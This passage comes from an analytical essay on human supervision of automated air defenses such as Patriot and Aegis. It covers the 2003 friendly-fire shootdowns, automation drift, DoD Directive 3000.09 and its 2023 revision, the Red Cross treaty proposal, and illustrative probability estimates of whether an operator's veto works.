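3. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991 strengthened the culture of quick reaction and trust in the system that the British board also described.
4. Training emphasized "rote drills" over judgment, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in the battery van and the battalion command post.
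5. Crews came to rely on the computer more than its record justified and accepted its recommendations with little checking.

The Army never tested an assumption that lies between the second and fifth steps. Developers knew that the computer misclassified tracks and expected operators to catch the errors, but nobody had measured how often they did when the Army went to war. If crews catch nine misclassifications in ten before anyone fires (an invented figure), supervision cuts wrong engagements tenfold, but it adds nothing if they catch none.

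Hawley thinks developers and crews "edged into" this position "by degrees" over about 25 years, as each upgrade added some automation to cope with harder threats. The operator's job changed from controlling engagements to supervising a computer that controlled them. No single upgrade made the change, so none prompted the Army to rethink training, procedures or the choice of crews. Human factors specialists were also slow to notice. Hawley's team reviewed about 20 years of their reports on Patriot and found that early assessments concentrated on matters such as controls, displays and symbols, and that later ones changed little. Several reports recorded early signs of the trouble, but officials usually set these aside as training problems to fix later, and then did not fix most of them.

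An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic firing mode was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Hawley thinks so much automation suited Safeguard, because the stakes were extreme and there was little else at that altitude to mistake for a warhead. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. If the engineer was right, its permission to fire automatically came from a system designed for much emptier airspace.

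Hawley had warned of much of this in an unpublished 1992 paper, and he recalls a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team telling him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in Iraq. A warning given 11 years ahead is more valuable than an explanation found afterward, but the laboratory did not publish the paper until 2005, so outsiders cannot easily compare the 1992 original with the events.

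The chain is also better at explaining why such accidents were likely than why they happened where they did. Up to 40 American Patriot units went to Iraq with the same software and similar training, and most shot down no friendly aircraft. A working IFF reply might have saved the Tornado even with every step in Hawley's chain in place.

### The test that repeated the war

The Army responded to the shootdowns with a software upgrade, Post-Deployment Build 6, and a plan to change who decided to fire. In 2003, a small crew in a battery's van had made that decision together with the battalion command post. Under the plan, the battalion would add a fire coordination center, modeled on the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. The new center would become the "trigger-puller". Hawley took this as an admission that two people in a van could no longer do the job. But it remained to be shown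 that the center would give the team a better picture of the sky and could decide fast enough against ballistic missiles.

The test unit trained from the fall of 2005 to the summer of 2006. Hawley's team observed the training and warned that the unit was completing events on schedule but its crews were not reaching the required standard. The operational test then produced the fratricides, dropped tracks and lost network links that Hawley calls "all-too-frequent".

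Because training was poor, this result is weak evidence against the fire coordination center, which a well-trained team might have used successfully. It is stronger evidence that better software could not make up for weak crews. The Army Evaluation Center reached the related conclusion that the new build required more of operators than the Army's training standard provided.

A finding like that should have counted in the release decision. According to Hawley, the request for a conditional release, which lets the Army issue equipment while some problems remain, mostly left out the human performance and training problems that the test had exposed. He attributes this partly to the Army's test design, which treated soldiers' performance as a support issue rather than part of how well the system worked, so a crew's mistakes counted for less than a software fault with the same effect.

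By 2017, the Army had added oversight to Patriot's chain of decisions, and instructors taught trainees how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army now accepts that the system can be wrong. But he found that courses were not much longer, that operators still moved on before they had mastered the job, and that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the test script.

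### More control for operators

The Defense Science Board reached its conclusions at about the same time as Hawley, using a different method. It called for more operator oversight and control, including changes to software, displays and training. Hawley quotes two unclassified extracts from the full report, in which the Board asks for a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

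The Board judged Patriot's missile defense in Iraq a substantial success, with eight certain intercepts and one probable, and did not condemn automation. It did ask for more human control. But it also expected future wars to be harder, with aircraft and missiles attacking together, which would leave people less time to exercise that control.

Hawley agreed with the Board in 2007. Ten years later he was more doubtful, and wrote that reliable human supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects an unreasonable thing to expect. The Board's remedy works only if training and better displays can enable a passive monitor to make competent judgments within seconds. The 2006 test could not settle whether they can, because the unit was undertrained.

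### McCarthy's account of drift

McCarthy studied the Tornado shootdown with a method called STAMP, developed by his thesis supervisor Nancy Leveson at MIT. STAMP treats safety as a matter of control, whereas an ordinary investigation follows a chain of failures back to the first broken part or mistaken person. Each level of an organization must enforce constraints on the level below and get reports on whether they are holding. An accident occurs when a constraint lapses or when someone's picture of the situation no longer matches reality, which can happen even if every part works as designed. Leveson also holds that organizations tend to move toward higher risk over time, and that they can detect this if they know what to watch.

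McCarthy finds two such movements before the Tornado was lost. The first was in identification. The aircraft's IFF equipment had probably failed, and the battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an older and weaker form of IFF that could have given a second check. The second was in communications. Commanders let the battery operate without its data link, which had been delayed, so that it could protect nearby troops.

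The missing link was also the usual route for the Mode 1 codes, so one decision removed the battery's view of other radars' tracks, its second form of IFF and its easiest source of narrower missile criteria. McCarthy stresses that the decision was deliberate, but he cannot establish whether the battalion considered misidentified aircraft when making it. The battalion may have believed that Mode 4 would be enough.

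This drift happened within the first days of a war, through one late shipment and a reasonable wish to protect soldiers, whereas the drift Hawley describes took about 25 years and no one chose it. A yearly review might have caught the slower drift but would have come far too late for the faster one, which needed a rule set beforehand for what a battery must do, or stop doing, when it loses its link. McCarthy recommends such criteria for batteries operating alone. He also wants an independent check of IFF codes, because the ground crew who load them would otherwise test the aircraft against the same list and would not detect an error in it.

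### Revising Aegis during the Red Sea fighting

The Navy had more practice than the Army at changing limits during a campaign. It had already revised its doctrines after the missile attacks of October 2016. After Houthi forces began attacking ships in late 2023, Navy officers said publicly that analysts ashore were studying recordings of the engagements and sending ships revised tactics and radar settings while the fighting went on, faster than in the past. They did not disclose the settings, so outsiders cannot tell whether a given revision widened the engagement envelope, narrowed it, or only helped the radar detect drones sooner. The checks each revision had to pass are not public either.

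Speed limits what a check can establish. Suppose analysts replay recorded tracks through a revised firing rule, and that two days of recordings contain 600 friendly flights (an invented figure). If none of them meets the rule, the analysts can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about one in 200:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of friendly flights without a match

With 60,000 flights the limit would be one in 20,000, but collecting data on that many could take months, while drones continued to attack. A sensible compromise is to release the change quickly for semi-automatic use and wait for more data before allowing automatic fire under it. It is not known whether the Navy did this.

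Fast revision also works better against some faults than others. Every time a drone gets close to a ship, the encounter is recorded and the crew wants to discuss it. But if a ship fails to recognize a friendly jet and does not fire on it, the error may leave no trace that anyone looks for. The Gettysburg's known IFF faults were still uncorrected more than a year into the campaign.

### The Pentagon's outer rule

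Commanders and engineers make all these changes under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, which applies to every American weapon with autonomous functions. The department first issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate".

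The directive also requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the engagement or get further input from an operator. In *NOTEWORTHY*, a commentary on the revised text, Scharre (2023) concludes that the Pentagon therefore cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography.

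This limit restricts air defenses less than it seems to, because it applies to individual engagements. A Patriot interceptor flies for seconds or minutes within a known radius, so each engagement can meet the rule even if the battery stays in automatic mode for a month. On this reading, the directive lets the commander decide how long a unit stays in automatic mode.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the services field them, but most air defenses do not. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that engage objects rather than people, when their purpose is local defense of a base or a crewed vehicle or ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for operators to counter manually. Scharre counts aircraft as objects, even though they carry people. The exemption depends on a weapon's intended use, which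 officials document when they buy it, not on the settings a unit later selects.

The 2023 revision changed several points that bear on automatic fire:

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon behaves as intended | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
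| Exempt defenses | People had to be located with the weapon | The weapon may be elsewhere on a network, or may protect a crewless vehicle |
| Modified weapons | No detailed guidance on which changes need new approval | New approval if algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or enemy countermeasures differ substantially |

Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 text, calls the last change particularly consequential. When the revision was released, Breaking Defense carried a description of it as "not a major policy change". Both views are fair, since the revision kept the phrase about human judgment word for word but enlarged the class of defenses that can skip senior review. A weapon in that class no longer needs a person beside it who could shut it down by hand. For weapons that protect crewless vehicles, the revision also dropped the condition that the attack be fast or large.

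The effect of the rule on modified weapons depends on what reviewers compare them with. Suppose engineers revise a set of threat criteria eight times, each revision makes 10 percent more friendly flights meet the criteria, and reviewers treat 10 percent as minor. After the eighth revision, about 2.1 times (1.1⁸) as many friendly flights meet the criteria as did originally. A reviewer who looks only at the previous version would never see a substantial change. The directive tells reviewers to compare a weapon with the scope of the last senior approval, which would catch the doubling, but an exempt defense may never have had a senior approval.

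Another provision requires a senior official to arrange for monitoring that identifies when a change in design or surroundings calls for more testing. This comes closer to addressing the trouble of 2003, when Patriot's software was much the same as before but the airspace around it was different. It is uncertain how well the Pentagon does such monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey, published by GAO in October 2026, of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The survey concerned a separate set of guidelines and was not about air defense, so it is only weak evidence here.

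The directive is under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, gave the defense secretary 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. Also in June, U.S. Senator Gallego (2026) asked the department how it would balance rapid adoption against the risk that enemies would manipulate autonomous weapons into causing friendly fire. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and said that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The 90 days ended on September 3, and no new text appears to be public.

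Approval of defenses against drones is becoming faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on September 28, 2026, that bars a service from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials must issue interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, and should finish legal reviews within 10 days of getting the information they need. They must also weigh the danger of delay as well as that of using the weapon. The memo does not change the rules for operational use, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Hegseth had issued a "corrected copy" by November 10, according to Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

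The case for the memo is that a base without a working defense is also at risk, and that a second review of an unchanged system adds little. The danger is that reviewers could interpret "material" too narrowly. A drone defense might pass its review on an isolated range and then move to a base with a busy runway, with no change in its equipment or purpose. The rule is sound if reviewers count the runway as a material change.

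### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants some of these limits in a treaty. In May 2021 it recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict, as well as those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons it proposed four kinds of restriction:

- on targets, to objects that are military by nature
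- on duration, area and scale of use
- on situations, to those where no civilians or civilian objects are present
- on control, so that people can supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off

A Phalanx gun firing at anti-ship missiles far from shipping lanes could meet all four restrictions. The restriction on situations would be much harder to meet for a warship in the Persian Gulf, with airliners overhead, or a battery near a city's airport. Read strictly, it could forbid automatic fire in the places where missiles threaten the most people, but a looser reading, that civilians must be outside the engagement envelope, would require little more than a careful captain already does.

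Supporters of a treaty can point to 2003, when Patriot's surroundings changed but the limits on its use did not, and nobody in the chain of command had to justify keeping them. An outside rule on duration or area would have required someone to do so. Opponents can reply that a fixed rule would be too strict for a saturation attack, when a defense has to cover a large area for as long as missiles keep coming. The American directive avoids this problem by tying the limits on time and area to the commander's intentions, but a commander can then widen them by intending a longer engagement or a larger area.

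### Is the veto a real limit?

Both the directive and the Red Cross proposal rely on a person who can step in. The main dispute about supervised defenses is whether that person limits automatic fire when only seconds remain to act.

Several facts support the view that the veto is real. Patriot and Aegis crews can abort missiles in flight, and in 2003 a second Patriot battery did not fire on another F/A-18 despite orders to launch. The 2023 directive also requires designers to give operators clear displays of what the system is doing and clear procedures for switching it off.

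Hawley thinks the same arrangements exist largely in name. American air and missile defenses have long had to operate under "positive human control". In his experience, nobody has clearly defined the term, it has had little effect on how people build or run the systems, and officials declare the requirement met when there is "a warm body at the system's control station". He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever mode it is in. This would include semi-automatic mode if operators fire whenever the computer recommends it.

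The two sides partly mean different things. An operator has the power to stop a shot if the button works and there is time to press it. To use that power well, the operator must also notice the engagement and know something that the computer doesn't. The chance of stopping a wrong engagement is roughly

chance of noticing × chance of having better information × chance of acting in time

With invented chances of 80, 25 and 50 percent, the veto stops one wrong engagement in ten. Raising the chance of acting in time from 50 to 100 percent increases this to one in five. Raising the chance of having better information from 25 to 80 percent instead increases it to about one in three.

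Operators with a veto will also stop some correct engagements. Suppose they stop half of all wrong engagements and 5 percent of correct ones (invented figures). In a war like the one in 2003, with two wrong engagements and nine correct ones, they would save one aircraft and let through 0.45 missiles on average. With two wrong engagements and 900 correct ones, they would still save one aircraft but let through 45 missiles. Hawley warns against supervising a system so closely, out of too little trust, that it cannot do its work.

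The veto is therefore a real limit when a trained crew has outside information and faces a slow or single threat. It has little practical effect when a crew is watching a Phalanx gun engage a fast missile, or when a Patriot crew is cut off from other radars. In those cases, nearly all the limits come from the settings chosen beforehand. Hawley advises building trust gradually, from experience of where a system fails, and training on hard cases. That could make the veto effective for some of these crews, but only where they have some time to think.

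### Recorded and unnoticed widening

A captain who activates a saturation package widens the engagement envelope deliberately. It is clear who gave the order and when, and the captain can cancel it. The Pentagon's wider exemption of 2023 is also deliberate, and anyone can compare its text with the earlier one. People can dispute and reverse such decisions. A useful record of a widened setting would include the old and new values, the reason, the evidence, who approved it and when it expires.

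Unnoticed widening leaves no such record, because often nobody changes a setting at all. The expected number of false engagements depends on three things:

friendly flights in reach × share that meet the firing criteria × share that later checks fail to stop

The expected number of false engagements depends on how many friendly aircraft fly past, what share of them meet the firing criteria, and what share of those the crew fails to stop. Only the second factor is in the computer's settings. In an invented example, 1,000 friendly flights pass a battery in a month, one in 1,000 meets the criteria, and the crew fails to stop one in ten of those, so the battery would expect 0.1 false engagements. In wartime, four times as many friendly aircraft fly past, and the crew now misses half because it has lost its data link and its most experienced officer. The expected number rises to 2, twenty times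 as many, although the battery's settings have not changed.

The loss of the data link in 2003 and of experienced Patriot crews after 1991 both belong in the last term of that formula. Commanders knowingly made the decisions behind both losses, the first to protect troops and the second as personnel policy, but nobody appears to have recorded either as a change to the limits on automatic fire. Decisions that widen the limits unnoticed in this way are probably the hardest to catch, because the people who approve a shipping delay or a shorter course do not think of themselves as setting an engagement envelope.

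A unit could detect this kind of widening by counting near misses, in which a friendly aircraft meets the firing criteria but a later check stops the shot. A rising count would alert the unit before anyone dies. Hawley cites anecdotal reports of such close calls in 1991, when Patriot crews used automatic mode against Scuds, and attributes them to classification and identification errors. None led to a shootdown, and the Army came out of the war more confident in automatic mode.
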